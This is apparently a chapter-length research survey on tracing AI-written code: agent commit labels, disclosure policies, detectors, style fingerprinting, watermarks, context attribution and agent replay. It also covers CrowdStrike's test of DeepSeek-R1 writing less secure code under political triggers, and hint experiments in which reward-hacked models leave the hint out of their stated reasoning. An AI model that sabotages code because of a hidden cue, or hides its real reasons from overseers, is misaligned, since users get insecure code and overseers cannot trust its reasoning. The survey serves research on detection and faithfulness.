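Session records such as those of Git AI exist only if someone set up the tool before the agent started work. For most other public code, researchers have to rely on whatever traces coding tools left in Git. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for such traces in more than 180 million repositories. They used World of Code, a research archive of project histories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosts, and compared its snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. Their census, dated June 2026, counts commits and projects rather than lines of code.

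### Four kinds of trace

Some agents, such as the open-source coding agent OpenHands, commit under their own accounts, so a search for the agent's email address finds its commits. Replit, a service for building programs in the browser, puts a standard phrase in its commit messages. Aider, a command-line assistant, adds "(aider)" to the developer's name in the author field, which makes each of its users look like a separate author. Khosravani and Mockus found 355 such developers in the December 2024 snapshot, with 25,215 commits between them.

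The fourth trace is an agent's configuration file, often a project instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `copilot-instructions.md`. It shows that somebody prepared the project for that agent, but not that anybody used the agent. People can also use an agent without adding such a file. The same snapshot contained only four Aider configuration files.

An agent can leave more than one kind of trace. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes appears as a commit's author. More often a developer is the author and the agent adds a line at the end of the message:

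```
Add a function that downloads a file

Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

In the October 2025 snapshot, a search of author addresses found 28,154 Claude Code commits. Adding a search of commit messages for this line, or for a "Generated with Claude Code" notice, raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. In the April 2026 snapshot, the two searches together found 25 times as many as the address search alone. Both totals miss Claude Code commits that carry neither trace, and nobody knows how many there are. These ratios also don't apply to every agent, since most leave one main kind of trace.

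| Agent | Commits, October 2025 snapshot | Commits, December 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot's autonomous agent | 1,127,201 | not given |
| Claude Code | 850,157 | 886,122 |
| Replit | 312,705 | 314,779 |
| Devin | 215,998 | 98,493 |
| Google Jules | 209,911 | 215,804 |
| Aider | 195,029 | 196,132 |
| OpenHands | 20,863 | 25,676 |
| Codex | 843 | 731 |
| CodeRabbit | 297 | 34,940 |

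The first column covers each agent's whole history up to that snapshot, and the second covers about five months. Claude Code's two totals are close, but the first covers eight months, so its monthly rate rose. Khosravani and Mockus attribute half of all agent commits in the later period to Claude Code. That share excludes Copilot's agent, which had the highest count in the earlier snapshot.

About 315,000 projects had at least one agent commit in the later period. In these projects, agents' share of commits, excluding routine bots, grew from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The share across all public projects must be lower, because this group leaves out every project with no agent commits.

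### Commits and pull requests give different rankings

Codex comes near the bottom of the table because it usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes. Projects often squash these changes into one commit, and the agent's name disappears from the history. The AIDev dataset, which tracks pull requests, contains 814,522 from Codex and only 5,137 from Claude Code.

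Khosravani and Mockus compared evidence from commits with evidence from pull requests. Their commit search detected Codex in 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests. A count based on pull requests would miss 79% of the repositories in which they found Claude Code commits. Either source alone would give a misleading ranking of the agents.

### How reliable the matches are

Khosravani and Mockus labelled 495 samples by hand to check their searches. Every sampled match on an agent's own account was correct. Sampled matches on message phrases were correct 75% of the time in the October 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the April 2026 snapshot. For author names, the share rose from 78.9% to 86.8%. Some of the false matches were people named Claude. Of 50 sampled configuration files, 92% belonged to the agent in question.

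The hand checks also exposed a faulty search pattern. The original search for Replit's phrase matched only four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. After Khosravani and Mockus added a second label that Replit uses, `Replit-Commit-Author:`, the search found 312,705.

Khosravani and Mockus call their combined total for Claude Code a lower bound. The count misses commits without any label, but it also includes false matches. The 75% figure pools several agents, so it can't be used to correct the Claude Code total. The total is probably still too low because users can easily remove the labels, but the hand checks don't prove this.

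### Why ordinary Copilot use barely appears

GitHub Copilot ordinarily suggests code while a developer types. The developer accepts a suggestion, perhaps changes it, and commits the file under her own name, so nothing in the commit history connects the code with Copilot. The autonomous agent at the top of the table is a different product that commits under its own identity.

In the December 2024 snapshot, Khosravani and Mockus report Copilot configuration files in 92,276 projects but traces of Copilot in fewer than 0.5% of commits. The project count may be wrong, because another table in the same paper gives 92,276 as the number of file versions. Counts of files and projects can differ widely. For Claude, 888,177 occurrences of configuration files came from 21,078 projects.

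Of those 21,078 projects, 63.6% also had at least one commit with a Claude label. In the rest, people may have set up the agent and never used it, or used it without leaving a label.

### Labels that projects ask for

Trailers such as `Co-authored-by: Claude` are labelled lines at the end of a commit message that programs can easily read. `Co-authored-by` presents the tool as a joint author. Some projects prefer `Assisted-by`, which credits the tool with help and leaves the person as the author. Khosravani and Mockus argue for a standard AI label modelled on `Signed-off-by`, the trailer contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit their code.

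Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for AI policies in 1,000 of the most popular active GitHub repositories and found them in 118. Of these, 92 allow AI-assisted contributions and 26 discourage them. They count 60 policies, or 6% of the repositories, as requiring disclosure, though the requirement is sometimes weak. For example, the policy of Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, only encourages contributors to disclose AI help with an `Assisted-by` trailer.

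The policies also differ in what they ask contributors to disclose. Ghostty, a terminal program, asks them to name the tool and describe how much it did. ClickHouse, a database, compares AI to a keyboard and doesn't require disclosure. Other projects ask only about "significant" or "substantial" use and leave contributors to decide what that means. Many ask for the statement in the pull request description, which usually stays on the hosting site, so someone who later runs `git blame` on a copy of the code may never see it.

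### How often people disclose

Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, measured how often contributors disclosed AI use between January and September 2026. In the median quantum computing project, 0.57% of commits had a line crediting an AI tool, versus 1.54% in the median comparison project. For pull requests, the medians were 0.43% and 4.56%, respectively. They counted only these attribution lines, so they would miss a disclosure written as an ordinary sentence, such as "I used Claude for the tests".

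These rates are far below the AI use that people report. In Li and colleagues' survey of the quantum software community, 715 of 917 respondents said they used AI for quantum tasks. A share of people and a share of commits aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that much AI use goes unlabelled. The rates can also depend on very few people. In one project, a single contributor accounted for 97% of the disclosed commits.

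Tool settings can also affect the disclosure rate. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code users can replace its label with any text, and that Cursor users and administrators can turn its label off. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases of the Visual Studio Code editor. A jump in the disclosure rate could therefore come from a software update rather than a change in how people work.

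Disclosure rates are best read as lower bounds on the share of commits that involved AI. They provide little information about how much AI contributed. If the commit with the download function had a Claude trailer, a reader would learn which tool was involved, but not whether it wrote `verify=False`, what the developer asked for or which files the agent had read.

### Detecting agents without their labels

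If nobody labeled a commit as AI-written, the remaining evidence is the commit itself. Horikawa and colleagues tested how well this evidence identifies AI-written code, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. They used labels to find commits by Claude Code, Copilot's agent, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, then removed the labels and trained classifiers to distinguish these commits from the rest.

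One detector uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. Its inputs are 32 measurements, such as the length of the commit message and the average number of changed lines per file. Another uses TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words in the message and code that are rare across commits. Horikawa and colleagues tested both on about 2.7 million commits from repositories outside the training data. Agents had written 5.9% of these commits.

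The word-based detector did better. Horikawa and colleagues report an AUC of 0.859 for it and 0.792 for XGBoost. An AUC of 0.859 means that, given one random agent commit and one random human commit, the detector scored the agent commit higher 85.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To flag individual commits, a detector also needs a cut-off score. At the cut-off that Horikawa and colleagues chose on separate data, the word-based detector caught about half of the agent commits, but only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from agents. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of human commits. Because human commits were so much more numerous, these errors made up two out of three flags.

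Most of the signal came from the commit messages. In the median repository, a typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one. Without the message measurements, XGBoost's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.645. Horikawa and colleagues also compared Claude Code commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month. On these pairs, a version of the word-based detector given only the code change scored 0.533, barely better than guessing. A developer who writes her own short commit message therefore removes most of what the detector uses, even if she leaves the agent's code unchanged.

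The detectors also did badly on agents that weren't in their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of training, the word-based detector's AUC for Claude Code was 0.524. XGBoost kept more of its ranking ability, with an AUC of 0.702, but at the chosen cut-off it detected only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

Accuracy also changed over time. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. In May 2026, fewer Copilot commits carried the standard text that Copilot pull requests often leave in the history. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low AUC, which would mean the detector partly relied on that text.

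All these results rely on counting a commit as "human" if it had no recognised AI label and did not come from a known bot, a weakness that is hard to avoid. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be agent commits whose labels somebody had removed, in which case the detectors are more precise than they look. But people who hide their use of AI may also edit the code and messages more, which would make their commits harder to catch.

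Horikawa and colleagues describe a case that shows how little evidence outsiders may have. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, because he thought an AI had probably written it. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no agent labels, and the public evidence doesn't settle who was right.

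### How many flagged commits would be wrong

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how common agent commits are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of agent commits and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. These rates are invented, and better than those of the detectors above. If $s$ is the agents' share of all commits, $r$ the share of agent commits that the detector catches and $f$ the share of human commits that it wrongly flags, then the proportion of flags that are correct is

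$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,r}{s\,r+(1-s)\,f}.$$

For 10,000 commits, this gives:

| Agents' share of commits | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 6% |

In the middle row, a researcher who counted every flagged commit as agent-written would report 875 agent commits when there were really 500. A maintainer who accused every flagged commit's author of using an agent would be wrong more than half the time. The same detector would be fairly trustworthy in a project where agents write half the commits.

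Horikawa and colleagues saw this effect in real data. Over about a year, Claude Code's share of their test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. The precision of a detector they had trained once and never updated rose from 2.8% to 32%, although it had not become better at telling the two groups apart. Many studies test detectors on equal numbers of human and AI samples, as in the bottom row of the table, which makes a detector look far more useful than it would be in most repositories.

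### Identifying the model from its style

Other researchers start with code known to be machine-written and try to identify the model that wrote it. For *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) had eight models write 32,000 C programs. They took an existing model for processing code, removed the half that generates text, and trained the rest to identify which model wrote each program. It was right 95.4% of the time when choosing among five models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. It distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

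Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, worked with 91,804 solutions to programming exercises in C, Go, Java and Python, written by versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. An existing code model first turns each solution into a list of 768 numbers, $h_{\text{base}}$. These reflect both the exercise and the style of the model that solved it. A second network learns to produce similar numbers, $h_{\text{com}}$, for solutions to the same exercise by different models. Subtracting them should leave the style:

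$$h_{\text{spec}}=h_{\text{base}}-h_{\text{com}}.$$

A classifier then uses $h_{\text{spec}}$ to identify which model generated the code. On exercises not used in training, its average accuracy was 98.4% for code with comments and 92.7% for code without. The subtraction contributed little. For Java without comments, accuracy was 92.65% without it and 93.17% with it.

Comments are especially useful for identifying the source of code. When Bisztray and colleagues removed them, the accuracy of one of their simpler classifiers fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on C, Go and Java, then tested it on Python. It identified the source of 93.5% of programs with comments, but only 69.7% without them.

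Neither group tested code edited to disguise its origin, but related work suggests that such edits could make attribution less reliable. Bisztray and colleagues cite CodeMirage, a test of telling AI code from human code, in which a combined measure of precision and catch rate fell from 0.95 to 0.65 after other models paraphrased the code. They also cite an attack that edited code to mislead two classifiers that identify human programmers, and it succeeded in 99% of attempts.

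Both classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they have to name one of their candidates even if the code came from a person or a model released last month. The exercises also differ from most professional work because each program stands alone, whereas an agent in a real project often imitates the files around it. In the download example, the agent has explicit instructions to do so, which presumably makes its own style harder to recognise. The four lines are also so conventional that several models might write them identically.

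### Watermarks

A company that runs a model can make its output easier to recognize by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that a program can detect later. Guo and colleagues describe one design that inserts patterns of Unicode characters into the output and another that adds redundant syntax. They judge that these methods work under controlled conditions but are of limited use in real investigations, because someone must have changed the generation process beforehand. Watermarks can't help identify existing code that lacks them, or code from a model whose operator doesn't add them.

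Ordinary editing could also damage such marks. A tool that strips unusual characters would remove the first kind, and a programmer tidying redundant code might remove the second. Short pieces of code such as `verify=False` are difficult to mark because they have no spare words to vary. Even a mark that survived would identify only the model or its operator, not the prompt or the reason for the setting.

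## Trigger words and DeepSeek-R1: testing which part of the prompt changed the code

Session logs, commit labels and style classifiers can at best identify the model that wrote `verify=False` and the context it had. To find out whether any of that context made the line more likely, researchers have to change the context and compare the resulting code. The US security company CrowdStrike describes a large experiment of this kind in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It tested whether DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, writes less secure code when the prompt mentions a subject that is politically sensitive in China.

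### 121 versions of one prompt

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. Each task came with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", followed by up to two extra phrases. One phrase described a client or setting, such as "for a financial institution". The other was geopolitical, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement that China bans. Neither phrase was relevant to the task. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations, including some that left out one or both phrases. It sent each task five times with each combination, producing 250 answers per combination and 30,250 per model.

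CrowdStrike ran the published weights of the full model rather than DeepSeek's app or online service, so no filter outside the model could have caused the differences. It also tested a smaller version of R1 and several models from other developers. Its write-up covers two open models from Western companies.

A separate language model scored the code in each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike analyst scored 85 randomly chosen answers by the same criteria, and the model agreed with the analyst about whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

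With no added phrase, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", though the relative increase is 43%. It also reports that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs, but doesn't give the rates. The smaller R1 showed much the same pattern, often more strongly. For the Western models, the write-up gives rates only for prompts without the added phrases, so readers can't tell whether the effect is specific to R1.

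R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. The write-up doesn't explain how the vulnerability rates account for refusals. If R1 tended to refuse certain kinds of task, the remaining answers would not be comparable with the baseline.

### How much the comparison establishes

The tasks, the model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, so if the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the added words caused the difference. They could have done so by influencing how the judging model assessed the code, since R1's code may well have contained the client's name and the write-up doesn't say whether CrowdStrike hid such clues from the judge.

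The Tibet result is not far beyond what chance could produce. A rate of 27.2% is 68 answers out of 250, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers and the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. This would be statistically significant for a single comparison, but among 120 altered prompts, about six would pass the same test even if no phrase had any effect. CrowdStrike says that several phrases had significant effects, but doesn't name its test or mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives the rate for a Tibetan control system but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

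The Tibet prompt also adds both a control system and a place to the baseline. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats earlier CrowdStrike figures from the Washington Post, in which 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system had flaws. If those figures come from the same test, the control system accounts for 3.8 of the 8.2 points and Tibet for the other 4.4. With 250 answers per version, a 4.4-point difference can't be reliably distinguished from chance. The same article gives 42.1% for code requested on behalf of Islamic State. That effect is much harder to explain by chance, but it isn't specific to Chinese politics, since a model might learn to treat a terrorist group differently under any government.

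The Tibet effect, if it is real, is a change in how often answers are vulnerable. If the phrase never made an answer safer, about 30% of the vulnerable answers (8.2 of every 27.2) would be vulnerable because of it, and the rest would have been vulnerable anyway. The data don't show which answers are which.

### Attempts to repeat the result

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, reports trying to repeat the result with a colleague in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They first copied CrowdStrike's approach with two of its prominent triggers and a control phrase, running 20 tasks five times each, and then switched to a judge that answered only yes or no. They also tried general programming problems, in case the triggers made R1 a worse programmer overall. Finally, they ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security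 test that uses static analysis (a program that searches code for known flaws) instead of a language model as the judge. gersonkroiz saw no noticeable difference between triggers and control in the security tests, and R1 solved the general problems normally.

These failures are weak evidence against the effect. With 100 answers per condition and true rates of 19% and 27.2%, an experiment would find a significant difference only about 28% of the time. With CrowdStrike's own sample size, it would find one about 60% of the time. In at least one of the replication's experiments, the baseline rate of vulnerable code was 85%, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so the tasks or the judge must have been very different. gersonkroiz says that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that neither replicator had a background in security. The public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the effect.

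A related experiment varied who the user claimed to be. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports that a static analyser found 916 security issues in 16,117 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The count per persona ranged from 34 to 71, with 48 for the neutral prompt, and the paper found no systematic pattern for this model or for Gemini 2.5. The experiment is weak evidence about R1 because it used different models and cues, but it makes it harder to assume that any irrelevant personal detail in a prompt changes the security of code.

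### Why a phrase might have this effect

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect. It thinks R1 was probably not trained deliberately to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour also changes its behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this association may have affected its code.

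Some evidence suggests that training can tie bad behaviour to a cue in the context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. After this training, DeepSeek-V3.1, which is newer than R1, appeared well behaved in standard tests. But it gave more misaligned answers under a system prompt about coding, and more still as the share of insecure code grew. In that experiment, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers. CrowdStrike's explanation depends on the reverse effect, in which political training leads to insecure code, and nobody has shown that for R1.

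Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which reposts part of the Washington Post's report, mentions two other possibilities. The model might be sabotaging its help under government directives, or its training data might contain poorer code from regions such as Tibet, perhaps including tampered-with code. All of these explanations predict more flaws after the phrase, so separating them would require access to the training data or the model's internals rather than further runs of the same prompts.

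### ContextCite: searching a context for the cause

CrowdStrike started with a short list of phrases it suspected. Someone investigating `verify=False` may have a context of several hundred pages and no particular phrase to suspect. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to score every piece of a context by removing random combinations of pieces and measuring how the output changes. Removing part of an input for this purpose is called ablation.

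ContextCite divides the context into $d$ pieces, usually sentences. For each ablation, it keeps a random subset of the pieces and records the choice as a list $v$, with a 1 for each piece kept and a 0 for each piece removed. It then runs the model on the shortened context to compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original output, without generating new text. To study a single expression, the investigator keeps all the preceding output fixed, so that $f(v)$ is, for example, the probability of `verify=False` after `requests.get(url, `.

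Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to add up. ContextCite therefore converts them to log-odds:

$$g(v)=\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}.$$

After $n$ ablations, it looks for a weight $w_j$ for each piece, and a constant $b$, that together predict the log-odds as closely as possible:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(g(v_i)-b-\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j v_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|.$$

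The last term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This method of fitting, called LASSO, suits the problem because an output usually depends on only a few pieces. In one example with a context of 98 sentences, 32 ablations were enough, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. Each piece's weight is its score. A high score means that the piece made the output more likely, but the piece may not support the output, because the model may have misread it.

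Cohen-Wang and colleagues check the scores against further ablations in two ways. They remove the $k$ highest-scoring pieces and measure how far the log-probability of the output falls. They also run new random ablations and add up the scores of the pieces that remain in each. The rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the output is called the linear datamodeling score. A value of 1 means that the sums put all the ablations in the right order.

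In tests on answering questions about documents and summarizing news articles, ContextCite with 32 ablations consistently matched or beat the alternatives. These included scores based on text similarity, gradients and attention (the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens). Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did badly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential piece more than 95% of the time. Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't test ContextCite on code.

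Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) returns to removing one piece at a time, but uses a smaller model to discard unpromising pieces before the main model tests the rest. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to use the model's attention weights to predict the effects of ablations.

### When two files contain the same pattern

Take new invented numbers for the download function. The instruction file and the request stay in place, and only the two source files that already use `verify=False` come and go:

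| Source files in the context | Probability of `verify=False` | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Either one | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Removing either file alone lowers the probability by only 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.55, so a method that removes one piece at a time again attributes little of the effect to either file.

ContextCite does better here because about a quarter of its random ablations remove both files. With equal numbers of all four combinations and no penalty on large weights, each file gets a weight of about 1.67. These weights correctly identify the files as important, but they predict the wrong probabilities, because the formula adds a fixed amount for each file, while in this example the first file adds 3.27 to the log-odds and the second only 0.08. Converted back from log-odds, the predictions are 0.77 with both files, 0.38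 with one and 0.10 with neither. Someone relying on them would expect deleting one file to help a good deal, when it would hardly help at all.

More copies make this worse. If ten files contain the setting, a random ablation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing all ten, so there is about a 3% chance that any of 32 ablations will do so. If none does, the scores would show little effect from any file. An investigator who suspects a repeated pattern should group the files that contain it and remove them together.

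Experiments on coding agents have found this kind of redundancy. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested project instruction files written by a language model and found that they raised costs without significantly improving accuracy. The files did help when the experimenters removed all other documentation from the projects. Before that, much of the files' content was also elsewhere in the repository, so adding or removing the files made little difference.

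The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared different ways of supplying context files over 291 runs by two agents on 17 tasks, and found no measurable effect on whether the code was correct. But in a repository whose file warned that its tests were expensive, agents ran the full test suite less often. A study that measured only correctness would have missed that the agents were following the file.

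### Long agent sessions

Because an agent supplies much of its own context, its earlier steps are also possible causes of what it writes. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal a finished session to the model one step at a time and measure how the probability of a chosen later action changes. If $C_{\le i}$ is the session up to step $i$ and $a$ is the action, the score of step $i$ is

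$$g_i=\log p(a\mid C_{\le i})-\log p(a\mid C_{\le i-1}).$$

They then remove individual sentences from the high-scoring steps to find which ones mattered. They tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on eight sessions they had constructed themselves. In one, an agent instructed to be very frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

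Such scores depend on the order of events. In the download example, the first source file the agent opens raises the probability of `verify=False` from 0.05 to 0.58 and gets a score of 2.45. The second raises it from 0.58 to 0.60 and gets 0.03. If the agent had opened the files in the opposite order, their scores would be swapped.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested both approaches on 1,351 sessions of up to 97 steps, some involving software development. Annotators had marked one step in each session as the main cause of an action. Revealing the session step by step ranked the marked cause first in 36.9% of cases overall, 62.1% for actions that served the user's task and 15.4% for refusals. Removing one step at a time ranked it first for only 37.2% of actions that served the task, but for about 60% of unsafe actions in two of the three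 collections of sessions, so neither method would be safe to rely on alone.

A language model judged which step caused each outcome, and another model and people reviewed its labels, but nobody had rerun the sessions to confirm that changing the marked step changed the outcome. Chen and colleagues also allow only one main cause per session, which doesn't suit a case like the two source files. Some of the "errors" may therefore be correct findings that disagree with the labels.

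Another option is to change a step and let the agent continue from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) asks a language model for a corrected version of one step in a failed session, then runs all the later steps again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, has the same agent repeat its decision at one step several times and compares the outcomes. Repeating an early step also repeats every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. So Shah looks for the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. When two steps cause a failure only in combination, his program uses Shapley values to divide responsibility between steps. In an artificial test with a known answer, the two responsible steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step received roughly zero.

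*TRACER* (2026) presents a method for deciding which tool results an agent should keep in its context and, unusually, compares the predicted effects with those measured in real reruns. Each test restarted an agent from a saved state, once with a tool's results shortened and once with them complete. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66, and 84% of the predictions had the right direction.

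### Why the same session may not happen twice

All of these reruns assume that the unchanged session would produce roughly the same output if repeated. Sampling is the most obvious reason it might not. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives the same output every time.

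In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1` gives 0.6. A model's calculation contains an enormous number of such sums. Companies that host models process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example where a tiny rounding difference changes the most probable next word from "eggs" to "butter", which can change the rest of the text. In a coding session, one changed token could lead the agent to open a different file.

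*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs differed across 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of the usual 16 nearly eliminated the variation in the probability of the top token, but it takes more memory and time. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a less demanding correction that slows the model by less than 4% for small batches on one type of processor. It makes the outputs more similar but doesn't guarantee that they are identical. Shah found that a model on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, repeated its output exactly.

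Small differences add up over a long session. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing (an invented rate), a session in which the model wrote 20,000 tokens would have only about a 14% chance of repeating exactly.

ContextCite avoids most of this problem because it measures the probability of text that already exists, and rounding barely changes it. But it needs token probabilities, which a hosted model may not supply. Without them, the investigator has to run the model many times and count how often the code appears. A hundred runs with both source files and a hundred without them would easily show a fall from 60% to 5%, but showing a fall from 60% to 58% would take about 9,500 runs of each version.

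The developer of a hosted model may also have withdrawn it or updated it under the same name, and tests on its successor would show only what the successor does. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't have this problem, because anyone with enough hardware can still run the published weights.

Tool results are also hard to reproduce, because a web page may have changed since the original session or a package may have a new version. The investigator can feed the recorded results back to the agent, but only while it makes the same calls as before. If it opens a file that the original agent never opened, the log won't contain a result for that call. A copy of the project from that time would supply the file, but not an outside service's response. Some calls, such as those that send an email or delete a database, are unsafe to repeat, so Shah limits his method to simulated tools.

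For `verify=False`, the investigator can hold the session fixed up to the edit and so avoid tool calls, but that won't show why the agent opened the two source files.

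## Hint experiments: whether a model's recorded reasoning is its real reason

Testing a context by removing parts of it takes many runs, and reading the session log often seems like a quicker way to get an answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and the log may keep it. A developer who wonders why an agent chose one library over another can find a paragraph there comparing the two. Git AI's claim to preserve the reason for each line relies on passages like this.

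A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its code. It becomes part of the context for the code that follows, so it can influence the code, but it may not mention the other influences. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the process that really produced the output. Researchers usually test it by creating an influence themselves and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

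### Planting a hint

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. Each model answered a question once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it.

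There were six kinds of hint. Two were statements, one that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and the other that the model had chosen it before. Three others gave the answer in data attached to the question, in the rules of an automatic grader, or in a message that described it as obtained through unauthorised access. The sixth was a visual pattern that pointed to the answer without stating it.

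*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also studied models that had learned to exploit flawed scoring, a behavior called reward hacking. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Following the hint earned a high score, so the models learned to follow it. According to Young, their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. If the score depends only on the final answer, training does not reward a model for explaining how it got there. The same could happen with coding models that learn from test results.

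### Why a mention proves less than an omission

If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning left it out, the reasoning is incomplete. Reasoning that mentions the hint may still be incomplete, because the model may also have favoured that answer for its wording, its place in the list or something it learned in training. The experimenters know to look for the hint because they planted it, but the test can't reveal influences they don't know about.

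A mention also doesn't show how much the hint mattered. If the reasoning cites the professor and then gives an argument from physics, researchers have to alter the reasoning to find out whether the argument affected the answer. Young describes earlier tests that cut short Claude models' reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

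A model that appears to leave a hint out of its recorded reasoning may not have used the hint, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), where CoT stands for chain of thought. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. If the second run had included hints at the right answers, all 16 changes could have been mistaken for the hidden influence of those hints. Anthropic's study corrected for random guessing, but METR points out that the correction treats all options as equally likely, although a model may already have ruled some out.

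*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling such omissions unfaithful. It argues that the test assumes a model's internal computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps. A short account can be accurate about what it includes. That is a fair defence of the reasoning, but it doesn't help an investigator much if the account omits the cause she is looking for.

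### Twelve open models

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint that used text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

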